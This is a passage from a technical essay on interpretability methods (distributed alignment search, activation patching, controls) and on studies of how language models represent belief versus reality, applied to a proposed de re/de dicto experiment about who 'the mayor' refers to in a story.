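Those stories also need new names. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a subspace to swap "dog" and "cat" at the layer where the answer appears. It scored 100% on held-out items in all three models they tested. When they applied it to the same task with "fox" and "owl", it changed at most 1.3% of the answers, so the subspace was specific to the words it was trained on. Adding a second pair of words to the training did not help with "fox" and "owl". A subspace for R that worked on new stories about Otto and Karl but not on one about Lena and Jonas would have the same fault.

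Transfer can also be partial. Desai and Nair looked for a shared representation of questions like "What did the student read?" and sentences like "The book, the author read", which both move the object to the front. They measured the shift in the log odds of the two possible next words, which is also the numerator of the recovery score. Directions trained on one kind of sentence shifted the log odds by about 10 when tested on the same kind, and by 6.2 or 7.8 when tested on the other, depending on which kind was used for training. The effect was also somewhat stronger when training and test sentences agreed in whether the object was a person or a thing. For the Otto items, the experimenter should therefore report results for familiar and unfamiliar cues separately, because an average could hide that a subspace is partly tied to one cue.

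Every result needs a random floor, the effect of swapping a random subspace of the same size. Steele and colleagues report their swaps on belief reports as margins over such a floor. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment, swapping along the direction they learned for the condition gave a recovery of 0.67, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. However, a random subspace does not control for the search that found the learned one, so Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS found nothing useful in small networks, but its accuracy rose above chance when the network had far more internal numbers than inputs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also lists tests on random models among the checks that studies should include.

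### How large the subspace should be

The number of directions, k, is called the rank. If k equals d, the swap copies the whole vector, so restricting it to chosen directions has no benefit. Since R has only two values, a single direction could be enough to store it, so it makes sense to start with k = 1 and try 2, 4 and 8 only if accuracy on held-out stories improves. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a follow-up to the original method, replaces this manual search with a version of DAS that learns k along with the directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that also reserves a subspace for activity with no effect on the task.

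A low-rank subspace may still hold more than the reading. Thavarasa and Sukumar's failure with "fox" and "owl" occurred at every rank from 1 to 8. A subspace can also store the values used to compute a variable instead of the variable itself, as Geiger and colleagues found in a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and DAS found a subspace that seemed to record whether the first word entails the second. When they searched inside that subspace, they could swap the identity of a single word with 97 to 98% accuracy, which showed that it stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In a different network, trained to judge whether pairs of objects match, the same search stayed near the 50% expected by chance, so that network did seem to store the relation itself.

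The reading in the Otto items is also a relation, because the report is de re when the woman whose terms apply is the speaker. A subspace that passes every test so far could hold "Ida's terms" and "Ida is speaking" as separate facts. To check, the experimenter can search inside it for a smaller subspace where patching swaps only the woman whose terms apply. If the search succeeds on new stories, the model probably stores the two facts separately and compares them later.

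## Experiments on belief and reality in model activations

Several groups have used these methods to study the contrast between what a character believes and what is true. Researchers have not yet used them to study the less simple contrast between de re and de dicto readings, but whatever a model uses to choose between belief and truth might also determine how it reads Ida's report about Anna.

### Lookbacks

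In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character didn't see what went in. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, and repeated the analysis on a larger Llama model and on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

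Prakash and colleagues found that the model looks up the word "coffee" when asked about it, rather than carrying the word forward through the text. They call this mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, is stored at the word "coffee" along with the content. The other, the pointer, appears at the end of the question. When an attention head matches the pointer to the address, it fetches the content. The references are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink came first or second in the story. The model uses the character and the container to find the drink's ordering ID, then uses that ID to fetch the word.

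The most telling experiment copied the activations at the prompt's last token from a donor run into a recipient run. The recipient's story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and its answer was "coffee". The donor's story had new drinks and named the characters and containers in the opposite order, so its answer was its first drink, "tea". Patching after layer 56 changed the recipient's answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the donor run had already retrieved the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which neither run had originally answered, so at those layers the patch carried a pointer to the first drink rather than the name of a drink.

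The same thing could happen with the Otto story, where a patch at the end of the question might copy a pointer to "the second man mentioned" instead of a reading. Suppose the recipient has a de dicto cue and mentions Otto first and Karl second, while the de re donor mentions Karl first and Otto second. The donor's answer, Otto, is then the second man. Copying the pointer would leave the recipient's answer at Karl, while copying the reading would change it to Otto.

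Prakash and colleagues also added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which should change some answers from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the activations at this sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, only patching both places worked. They attribute this gap to a mismatch between the pointer and the address, since patching one place changes only one of them. A sweep that patches one token at a time can therefore miss information that is present in the model.

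### Belief heads

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes and runs interpretability experiments. In one project, the system looked for attention heads that matter when a belief conflicts with a fact. A typical prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles. It then ends with either "James thinks the final is held in", where the right answer is Los Angeles, or "In reality, the final is held in", where it is New Jersey. The system switched off selected heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, and measured accuracy on both endings.

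| Heads switched off | Accuracy on James's belief | Accuracy on reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

Each score compares the probabilities of two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The scores of 34% and 21% are well below that, which means the model now tended to answer from reality when asked about James, or from James's belief when asked about reality, rather than guessing. Switching off random heads had little effect.

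These heads may be responding to the wording of the question, since one prompt contains "James thinks" and the other "In reality". In all seven models where the system found a single head for attributed beliefs, the head was in one of the first six layers. In two small Qwen models it was in the first layer, where a head can draw only on individual words and their positions. Both readings of Ida's report contain the verb "believes", so a head that responds to such verbs could not distinguish the two readings.

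### A slot for the colour and a router for the question

Steele and colleagues published the closest experiments in July 2026. A typical text reads, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," with the two sentences in random order. The text then continues with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", and the model supplies a colour. Models without instruction training also received a few worked examples, worded differently from the test items so that the models could not succeed by copying a pattern. When the ending did not specify belief or reality, the models usually gave the real colour.

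Steele and colleagues first used DAS to find a subspace at the colour word that controls the answer about Anna's belief. Swapping in this subspace from a text with another colour made the model give that colour as Anna's belief. Swapping it also changed the answer about reality, without further training, with 89 to 95% of the effect it had on the answer about belief. The result held at five layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, and with materials instead of colours. They call this subspace a value slot, which stores a colour without recording whether the colour is real or only believed.

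In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the activation at a colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether the word belonged to the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the activation holds this information outside the subspace that controls the colour, which works the same way for both sentences. An experimenter who relied on the probe would have looked for the belief-reality switch at the wrong token.

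The slot also holds beliefs that the text never states. In the task with two painters, Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but does not see Ben paint it red, so the model must infer what Carol believes. In models without instruction training, a subspace learned from stated beliefs had most of its usual effect on inferred ones, and vice versa. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47%. The Otto story also relies on inference, because no sentence names Anna's suspect. A subspace learned from texts that state a suspect might therefore transfer to it only partly.

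Steele and colleagues found that the model's choice between belief and reality depends on the last token of the question. At that token, one subspace makes the model answer from Anna's belief and another makes it answer from reality. The researchers call these subspaces routers.

### The mismatched-colour control

Swapping activations at the end of the question could change the answer by copying the donor's colour instead of its choice of belief or reality. To tell these apart, Steele and colleagues used donors about a different object in a different colour. Suppose the cup in the recipient is red, but Anna believes it is blue. The recipient ends with "The cup is", and the model would normally answer "red". The donor is about a bowl that someone believes is green.

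| Recipient's answer after the swap | What the swap did |
|---|---|
| Red | Nothing |
| Green | Copied the donor's colour |
| Blue | Copied the choice of belief over reality |

If the bowl were also blue, the answer "blue" could mean that the swap had copied either a colour or a choice. The mismatch removes this ambiguity, as donors with the men's roles reversed do for the Otto story.

In every model, the swap changed 100% of the answers to the recipient's own believed colour and none to the donor's colour. Swaps in the other direction, from a donor about reality, worked equally well, changing answers about belief to the recipient's own real colour. The swap could not have been copying a pointer to the first or second colour mentioned, because the sentences were in random order and such a pointer would have been wrong about half the time.

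Steele and colleagues then tested whether the two routers were the same mechanism by using each in place of the other. Before running Mistral and OLMo-2, they had decided to count the routers as separate if less than 30% of the effect carried over.

| Model | Slot effect that carries over between belief and reality | Largest router effect that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% |
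| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% |

The OLMo-2 slot figure averages 89% in one direction and 85% in the other, and the routers are nearly at right angles to each other. This matters for the reading variable R because the causal model treats it as one variable with two values, while a language model might have one subspace that produces the de re reading and another that produces the de dicto reading. Experimenters should therefore train a separate subspace for each direction before assuming that one subspace does both.

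To check whether a router depends on particular words, Steele and colleagues trained one on texts with "believes" and applied it to texts with "reckons" and "is convinced". It worked with both, and the donor's colour appeared at most 1.4% of the time. They ran this check only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The router therefore does not depend on one verb, but all three expressions attribute a belief to someone.

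One control, copying the belief router into a question that already asks about a belief, should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it sometimes disrupted the answer. On Mistral the control was uninformative because copying the router preserved about as many answers as copying a random subspace (67% and 63%). Steele and colleagues suspect that the donor texts produce slightly unusual activations in such questions. The corresponding check for the Otto story, copying from a de re donor into a de re recipient, could fail for the same reason, so an experimenter should run it before interpreting any changed answers.

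### Paintings, yesterday and what might have been

In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues asked whether the same mechanism serves other contexts that depart from present reality. Their texts give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a film, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation, for example. A typical item states that a cup is blue in reality but green in the painting, then ends with "Consider the cup." They swapped subspaces at the final word, "cup", and counted how often the model then gave the painting's colour. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B at layer 34 of 36:

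| Subspace swapped | Answers with the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One direction, computed as the difference between averages | 58.3% |
| One direction learned by DAS | 88.3% |
| Two directions learned by DAS | 96.7% |
| Four, eight or 16 directions learned by DAS | 100% |

Random directions score high because a full-strength swap along almost any direction carries over some of the donor's colour. A success rate of 58% would therefore not be evidence of a router, and even the perfect score is only about 42 percentage points above the random baseline. Averaged over three runs, one learned direction reached 96% and a random one 56%. The computed direction did no better than chance, although it came from the contrast the experimenters were looking for.

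Layer 34 is close to the output, where a swap might just copy the word the model is about to produce. Steele and colleagues therefore repeated the mismatched-colour control with paintings, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. The answer changed to the recipient's own painting colour, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. This supports the router explanation, though less clearly than the belief result, where the rate was zero.

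They then learned an eight-direction subspace from hypothetical texts ("If things were different, the cup would be green") and applied it unchanged to beliefs, the past, possibilities and paintings. To summarise the results they calculated a transfer index:

transfer index = (effect on the new context − random floor) / (effect on the original context − random floor)

An index of 0 means the swap works no better than swapping a random subspace, and 1 means it works as well as in the context used for training. For example, if the swap changes 82% of answers in the new context and 100% in the original one, and a random subspace changes 33%, the index is 0.49/0.67, or about 0.73. Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count an index of 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism.

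| Model | Average transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

All three averages pass, but the lowest runs for Qwen and Falcon3 fall below 0.7. Subspaces learned from paintings transferred less well to other contexts. Another subspace, learned from statements about the past, also worked on statements about the future, which were not in its training data.

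The shared subspace is consistent with the finding that belief and reality have separate routers, because the transfer is among contexts that depart from present reality, while the separation is between those contexts and reality. It is not yet known whether any two of the contexts that depart from reality have separate routers.

### Photographs and Python lists

The main follow-up since July 2026, by another group, is *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), which studied beliefs that become outdated. In one task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and then Bob drives it to Juniper Lane. The model must answer where Alice would go to find it. In a parallel task, a photographer takes a picture before the truck moves, and the model must answer where the photograph shows it. A third task uses Python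 code, in which a copy of a list keeps its old values after the original changes, while a second name for the same list gives the new ones.

Sahin and colleagues patched the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token. In their most useful comparison, the donor and recipient prompts had the same correct answer but differed in whether Alice's belief was outdated. Copying the donor's answer would therefore change nothing, but copying whether the belief was outdated should move the recipient's answer towards the other street. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, patching heads in layers 29 to 35 moved the answer this way. A largely different set of heads, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer itself.

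Mostly the same attention heads mattered in all three tasks. A steering vector computed from the photograph task shifted answers about Alice's belief slightly more than one computed from the belief task did. Transfer to the Python task was weaker, with 36 to 39% of the effect of a vector computed from Python code. These results suggest that the models use a general mechanism for outdated information instead of one specific to beliefs.

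In the Otto story, Anna is wrong about the mayor on both readings, so a signal that her belief differs from reality cannot distinguish the readings. Sahin and colleagues also caution that with only two possible places, a pointer is hard to tell from a simple bias towards one place. They recommend using three or more candidates, or questions that distinguish between Alice's information and Bob's.

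Neither group tested the two readings. Steele and colleagues state that their texts contain no substitution of co-referring terms and no de re/de dicto contrast. Anna and the narrator both call the object "the cup" and disagree only about its colour. To create the ambiguity, they would have to disagree about which object fits the description, as Anna and Ida disagree about who is mayor.

### Fauconnier's Access Principle

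Steele and colleagues use the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's work to connect their results to de re and de dicto readings. In *Mental Spaces*, Fauconnier describes understanding a text as building partial situations, or spaces, for what is true, what someone believes, what a film shows and so on. Connectors link a person or thing in one space to a counterpart in another. Under his Access Principle, if a connector links a to b, a speaker can refer to b by naming or describing a.

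In Fauconnier's example, someone introduces James Bond, the top British spy, to Ursula as Earl Grey, a wealthy tea importer, and she finds him handsome. The de dicto reading is "Ursula thinks the wealthy tea importer is handsome", which describes the man as he is in her beliefs. The de re reading is "Ursula thinks the top British spy is handsome", which describes him as he is in reality, and the connector links him to his counterpart in her beliefs. In the Otto story, "the mayor" can likewise refer to Karl, who is the mayor in Anna's beliefs, or it can describe the real Otto and so refer to his counterpart in her beliefs.

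Fauconnier therefore expects the ambiguity wherever two spaces contain counterparts, not only with verbs like "believe". Suppose that in a film, the real mayor plays a butcher and an actor plays the mayor. "In the film, the mayor takes the money" could mean that the butcher takes it or that the mayor in the story does. Sentences with dates, such as the one about the pope in 2010, fit the same pattern. Fauconnier adds that the number of readings a sentence has depends on which spaces the conversation makes available. This fits Fodor's bus driver example, where two attitude verbs gave three readings.

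Steele's web note, also titled *Mental Spaces*, calls the Access Principle "a routing claim" because a model has to choose which counterpart a phrase refers to. If the routers make this choice, an edit learned from beliefs should also change how the model interprets descriptions in sentences about films, dates and hypothetical situations.

Many semanticists treat belief reports as a special case because they are referentially opaque. Steele and colleagues found that models represent belief and hypothetical situations no more differently than other pairs of context types, and they regard this as support for Fauconnier. This evidence is weak, because nothing in their texts depended on whether a phrase was the speaker's description or the believer's. A model that ignored the distinction could produce the same result.

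### Testing the routers on "the mayor"

The direct test is to learn the belief and reality routers from texts without any attitude report about the theft, then see whether they change how a model interprets "the mayor" in Ida's report. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write texts about other towns, such as "Lena is the mayor. Bruno thinks Jonas is the mayor." End them with "In reality, the mayor is" or "According to Bruno, the mayor is".
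2. Use DAS to learn one subspace at "mayor" that makes the model answer from reality and another that makes it answer from the character's belief. Use donors and recipients with different names, so that a copied name is easy to recognise.
3. Keep both subspaces fixed and apply them at "mayor" in Ida's report about Anna, in new stories. Swap the reality subspace into texts with a de dicto cue, and the belief subspace into texts with a de re cue.

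Because the training texts end this way, the experimenter learns and tests the subspaces at the same word. Steele and colleagues' swaps at "cup" in "Consider the cup" are a precedent. The last token of "Whom does Anna suspect?" is a worse site because the whole question is already about Anna's beliefs, so a router there might affect the theft instead of the description.

To detect that problem, the experimenter can make a third man the real culprit by adding the sentence "Emil took the money, though neither woman knows it" to the story. Suppose the recipient has a de dicto cue, so the answer before the swap is Karl. The donor is a text about Lena's town that asks who is really mayor.

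| Anna's suspect after the swap | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Otto | The router determines whose facts identify "the mayor" |
| Emil | The router has moved the whole theft from Anna's beliefs to reality |
| Lena | The swap has copied the donor's answer |
| Karl | The swap has had no effect |

If the answer is usually Otto, and the belief router changes Otto back to Karl in texts with a de re cue, this would be good evidence that the routers also help to interpret descriptions. The training texts contain none of the forcing contexts, so the subspaces could not have learned the wording of the cues. They might still respond to phrases like "in reality" and "according to", so the experimenter should vary these phrases.

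The choice of model matters too, because Ida's report describes one person's view of another's belief. When Steele and colleagues asked what Anna thinks Ben believes about a cup, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 9% of the time without instruction training and 94% with it. The instruction-trained models are therefore the better candidates, provided they pass the screening test. Even strong models can struggle with more deeply nested beliefs. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a recurring type of error to models using evidence about a shallower chain of beliefs.

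A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because a description inside a belief report might have its own router. Steele and colleagues found that a belief about another person's belief uses the same value slot as an ordinary belief but has its own router, as do past beliefs and paintings within beliefs. To check whether this is also true of descriptions, the experimenter can train a second pair of subspaces on the de re and de dicto versions and apply them to the simple questions about who is mayor. If these subspaces change the answers about Anna's suspect in new stories but not the answers about who is mayor, the model probably interprets the description with a separate mechanism.

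## Separating the reading from the words that signal it

The basic patch copies an activation from the de re version of the Otto story into the de dicto version. The donor differs from the recipient in its reading, and also has "Ida" and "Anna" swapped in its cue, so even a recovery of 0.8 doesn't show whether the patch copied the reading or something about the cue. Because the women swap roles in half the items, other donors differ from the recipient in only one of these ways, and the experimenter can use them to measure each contribution separately.

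### Crossed donors

In the recipient, Ida reports Anna's belief, and the cue puts the report in Anna's terms, not Ida's, so the reading is de dicto and the model names Karl. When Anna is the speaker in the donor, the same cue forces the de re reading, because Anna's terms are now the speaker's own. If the cue instead puts Anna's report in Ida's terms, the donor has the same de dicto reading as the recipient but the other cue. Together with the two donors in which Ida speaks, these two donors cover all four combinations of reading and cue.

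If a patch carries the reading, it should change the answer to Otto whenever the donor is de re. If it carries only whose terms apply, copying "Ida's terms" into the recipient would produce the de re answer even when the donor is de dicto, because Ida is the speaker in the recipient. The table gives the recovery each hypothesis predicts, next to an invented result.

| Donor's speaker | Donor's cue | Donor's reading | Prediction if the patch carries the reading | Prediction if it carries whose terms apply | Invented result |
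|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Anna's, not Ida's | De dicto | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Anna | Ida's, not Anna's | De dicto | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Anna | Anna's, not Ida's | De re | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Ida | Ida's, not Anna's | De re | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

Each result is an average over donors in which Otto is the mayor and donors in which Karl is. If the patch also copies the donor's answer, all four averages rise equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

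Let E(r, c) be the average recovery from donors with reading r and cue c, where "same" and "other" compare the donor with the recipient. Then:

reading effect = ½ [E(other, same) − E(same, same)] + ½ [E(other, other) − E(same, other)]

cue effect = ½ [E(same, other) − E(same, same)] + ½ [E(other, other) − E(other, same)]

The reading effect is the average gain from changing the donor's reading while its cue stays the same. The cue effect is the average gain from changing the cue while the reading stays the same. With the invented numbers:

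reading effect = ½ (0.14 − 0.02) + ½ (0.82 − 0.62) = 0.16

cue effect = ½ (0.62 − 0.02) + ½ (0.82 − 0.14) = 0.64

The two effects always add up to the difference between the last row and the first, which is 0.80 here. An experimenter who used only the ordinary donor in the last row would report a recovery of 0.82 and might claim to have found a reading variable, although four fifths of the effect came from the cue.

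The patch might also copy who is speaking. Putting "Anna is speaking" into a recipient in Anna's terms makes the report de re, so the two middle rows would score 1 and the other two 0. Both effects would then be zero, although the patch had changed many answers. The interaction reveals this case:

interaction = E(other, other) − E(other, same) − E(same, other) + E(same, same)

It would be −2 if the patch copied only the speaker, and it is 0.08 in the invented result. Experimenters should therefore report all four averages.

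Even a reading effect of 1 leaves one rival explanation. The patch could carry both whose terms apply and who is speaking, and the model could work out the donor's reading from these afterwards. Such a patch produces the same four scores as a patch that carries the reading itself.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used donors of this kind to study multiple-choice questions. They hypothesized that a model first finds the position of the right option and then fetches its letter. Some donors differed from the recipient in both the position of the right option and the letters. With these donors, an edit that carries the position should produce the recipient's letter at the donor's position, while an edit that carries the letter should produce the donor's letter. On easy science questions, DAS edits to Gemma-2 2B gave the predicted output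 in 76% of cases for the position and 88% for the letter, averaged over layers. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling of donors can leave out crucial settings. In the Otto items, drawing donors only from texts in which Ida speaks would leave out both middle rows.

### Donors with other names

A donor about Lena's town shows whether a patch copies a name, as the mismatched colours did in Steele and colleagues' experiments. But a patch can also carry a pointer to a name, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a way to tell the two apart. They gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. The donor's question was about Ann, who came second in the donor's list and loved pie there. They then patched the last token:

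| Answer after the patch | What the patch carried |
|---|---|
| Jam | The position of the answer, since jam is second in the recipient |
| Ale | The name "Ann", which the model looked up in the recipient |
| Pie | A pointer to "pie", or the word itself |

In longer lists, with 20 groups of three items each, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donors whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the recipient to separate the two explanations of "pie". In Gemma-2 2B, patching just before the model retrieved the answer did not produce "cod", because the pointer had nothing in the recipient to point to, but patching one layer later did.

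In the Otto story, the "ale" case is the one that can be mistaken for a change of reading. A patch that carries "look up Ida's view" leads to Otto in the recipient, because Ida thinks Otto is mayor. Renaming only the men would not reveal this, so the donor's women also need different names, such as Ruth and Clara. A pointer to either name then matches nobody in the recipient, while a patch that carries the reading should still produce "Otto". This control rules out copied names and pointers tied to names. It does not rule out a pointer to "the first woman mentioned", so the order in which the women appear also has to vary independently of the reading.

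### Placebo donors

A placebo donor contains the cue but no attitude report. "Every town needs a mayor" is suitable because it describes nobody in particular and has no reading to record, and "mayor" is its fifth word, as in the report about Anna. Ida saying, "The mayor took the money" doesn't work as a placebo. Whether "the mayor" means Otto or Karl still depends on whose terms she is using, so the sentence poses much the same problem as the report.

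The experimenter runs the placebo sentence once with each cue, each time copying the activation at "mayor" into the recipient. If the answer moves towards Otto only with the cue that puts the sentence in Ida's terms, information from the cue is enough to produce the effect without a belief report.

Placebos in which Anna speaks help to interpret a positive result. If the effect depends on which woman the cue favours, the patch carries information about whose terms apply. If it depends on whether that woman is the speaker, the model has already computed that the speaker is using her own terms, which is close to a reading variable set in advance. A negative result does not rule out one rival explanation, because a model might carry the cue's information to "mayor" only when a belief report makes it relevant.

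### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An edit to the reading should also leave the model's other information intact. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores edits on this requirement, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other things. Suppose the recipient is "Paris is in the continent of" and the donor is about Tokyo. Copying the donor's values for the continent subspace into the recipient should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same edit to "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

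Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the donor's value

Iso = share of swaps that leave another attribute at the recipient's value

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

These are some of the results for Llama2-7B:

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained for Cause and Iso together | 60.1% | 65.6% |

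Training for both requirements helped, but none of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent could be separated. Steele and colleagues adopted RAVEL's standard in their work on paintings and other departures from reality, and say they only partly met it.

For the Otto items, the swap should change the answer about Anna's suspect but not answers to other questions, such as who made the report, who Anna thinks is mayor and which woman's name comes first in the cue. Adding these other questions to the DAS training would discourage a subspace that also carries the cue. However, the model can still attend to the original cue after a swap at "mayor", so a right answer about the order of the names is only weak evidence that the subspace excludes the cue. A wrong answer is more informative because it suggests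 that the swap also carried over the donor's cue.

"In whose terms is the report?" doesn't belong on this list, because changing the reading should change the answer even if Ida is still the speaker. The reading and whose terms the report uses may be as hard to separate as country and language, and failing to separate them would not be evidence against a reading variable.

### Erasing the cue

The experimenter can also remove information about the cue from what the patch copies. The first step is to find the directions from which a linear classifier can tell which cue the text contained. One method in RAVEL trains a classifier while searching for the directions whose removal hurts it most. Huang and colleagues used the resulting subspace for swaps, but it could equally serve for erasure. If the columns of C are those directions, at right angles and of length 1, the edited activation is

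h(new) = h(r) + (I − C Cᵀ) (h(d) − h(r))

where h(r) and h(d) are the recipient's and donor's activations and I leaves a vector unchanged. The edit copies everything from the donor except its position along the directions in C, where the recipient keeps its own values.

Erasing the cue separates it from the reading only if the items are balanced. If every de re text had one cue and every de dicto text had the other, a classifier for the cue would also classify the reading, and erasing one would erase both. In balanced items, neither the cue nor the speaker predicts the reading by itself, so the experimenter can erase the cue and the speaker and see whether a reading effect remains. If it does, the patch probably carried the result of comparing the two, which is what a reading variable would hold. This addresses the rival explanation that the crossed donors did not rule out. However, a linear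 method can miss traces of the cue that the model's later layers can still use.

If erasure makes the reading effect disappear, it may simply have damaged the activation. The experimenter should therefore also erase random subspaces of the same size. Steele and colleagues ran this control when they removed their routers from otherwise unedited runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the matching router cut accuracy from 95.6% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2.2% on questions about reality. Removing eight random directions left the answers almost unchanged.

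### Random subspaces and control tasks

Setting the random floor takes more than one random subspace. In work on paintings by Steele and colleagues, three random steering directions, tested in the same way at the same layer, changed between 2% and 57% of the answers, so the team compared its own direction with 20 random ones. An experimenter working on the Otto items should do the same and calculate the reading effect for every random subspace, because a high raw recovery may consist mostly of the cue effect.

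Because random subspaces don't control for the search that DAS performs, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, added control tasks. They took 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier word. For the control version they replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give" and trained the method to produce those instead. Nothing in English grammar links gender to "dog", so success on the control task reflects the method's flexibility. They define selectivity as the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. For Pythia-6.9b, measured as changes in log odds, the averages were:

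| Method | Effect on the real task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but it was less selective than either simpler method. However, it was the most selective in the three smallest models, sometimes only narrowly. More flexible methods are now available. *MIB* led to a competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods located variables substantially better. Such methods may also fit arbitrary answers more easily, which makes control tasks more important.

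A control task for the Otto items would train a subspace to produce "dog" from de re donors and "give" from de dicto donors. If this worked nearly as well as producing the right man's name, we would learn little about the model from the original result. Even if the control worked much less well, the subspace might still encode the cue rather than the reading, because both tasks use the same cues.

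### Testing one kind of cue with another

The cue about terms settles the reading depending on who is speaking, and the cue naming a man settles it depending on who is mayor. In the strongest control, the experimenter learns a subspace from items with the cue about terms, then applies it unchanged to items with the cue naming a man. If the subspace encoded only whose terms apply and who is speaking, it should fail on the new items, because their cue does not mention anyone's terms.

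Paraphrases are an easier version of this test. Steele and colleagues learned a router from one sentence about a painting, and it still gave the painting's colour in at least 98% of cases when the sentence used "shows", "depicts" or "according to". But those paraphrases all convey the same information, so a state that stored the cue's meaning would also pass.

In some pairs, the donor and recipient should also have different kinds of cue. If the cues always matched in kind, a subspace could succeed by storing whose terms apply for one kind and which man to rule out for the other, with no values in common. Copying from a de re donor that names a man into a de dicto recipient with a cue about terms works only if the subspace uses the same values for both kinds.

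A failed transfer is harder to interpret. A model that answers those items by ruling out a name may never form a reading in them, so the subspace would have nothing to represent. The model could still have a reading variable that the cue about terms sets.

Transfer will probably be partial, and the experimenter can measure it with a version of the transfer index from Steele and colleagues. Let E(A→B) be the reading effect when a subspace learned from cues of type A is applied to cues of type B, and F(B) the average effect of random subspaces of the same size on type B:

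transfer index = (E(A→B) − F(B)) / (E(B→B) − F(B))

The ceiling here is the effect of a subspace learned from type B itself. Steele and colleagues instead used the effect on the original type, E(A→A). In their three models that effect was 100%, so there was little room for the choice to matter. For the Otto items it could. Suppose the random floor is 0.10 for both kinds of cue, and the other effects are as follows (all invented):

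| Learned from | Tested on | Reading effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cues about terms | Cues about terms | 0.80 |
| Cues about terms | Cues naming a man | 0.50 |
| Cues naming a man | Cues naming a man | 0.60 |

The formula gives 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. With the ceiling from the original type, the index is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. Steele and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 lies between these values, so the experimenter has to choose the ceiling in advance. The index also becomes unstable if the ceiling is close to the floor, since small random differences can then produce almost any value.

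### How far grammar transfers

Published work on grammar shows what partial transfer looks like. "I know who the man liked" is complete, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". In the first sentence, linguists call "who" a filler and the missing object after "liked" a gap. The same dependency occurs in other constructions, including relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven such constructions in Pythia models. Desai and Nair's experiment, described earlier, was a follow-up with two of these constructions.

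Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. One control task used subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other had the same possible next words as the real task, but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object. In single-clause sentences, the direction transferred significantly better to the unseen construction than to either control at every position. The second control matters most here because it rules out a direction that only makes a full stop more likely. A bad edit to the Otto story might similarly only make "Otto" more likely.

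The direction also depended on whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), a distinction called animacy that linguists don't usually expect to affect sentence structure. The table shows how much larger the effect was, in log odds, when training and test sentences matched in animacy, and when the test construction was among those used in training. The study codes a match as +1 and a mismatch as −1, so these differences are twice its published coefficients for Pythia-1.4b.

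| Position | Same animacy | Construction used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 2.16 | 1.34 |
| "the" | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Noun ("man") | 1.20 | 0.84 |
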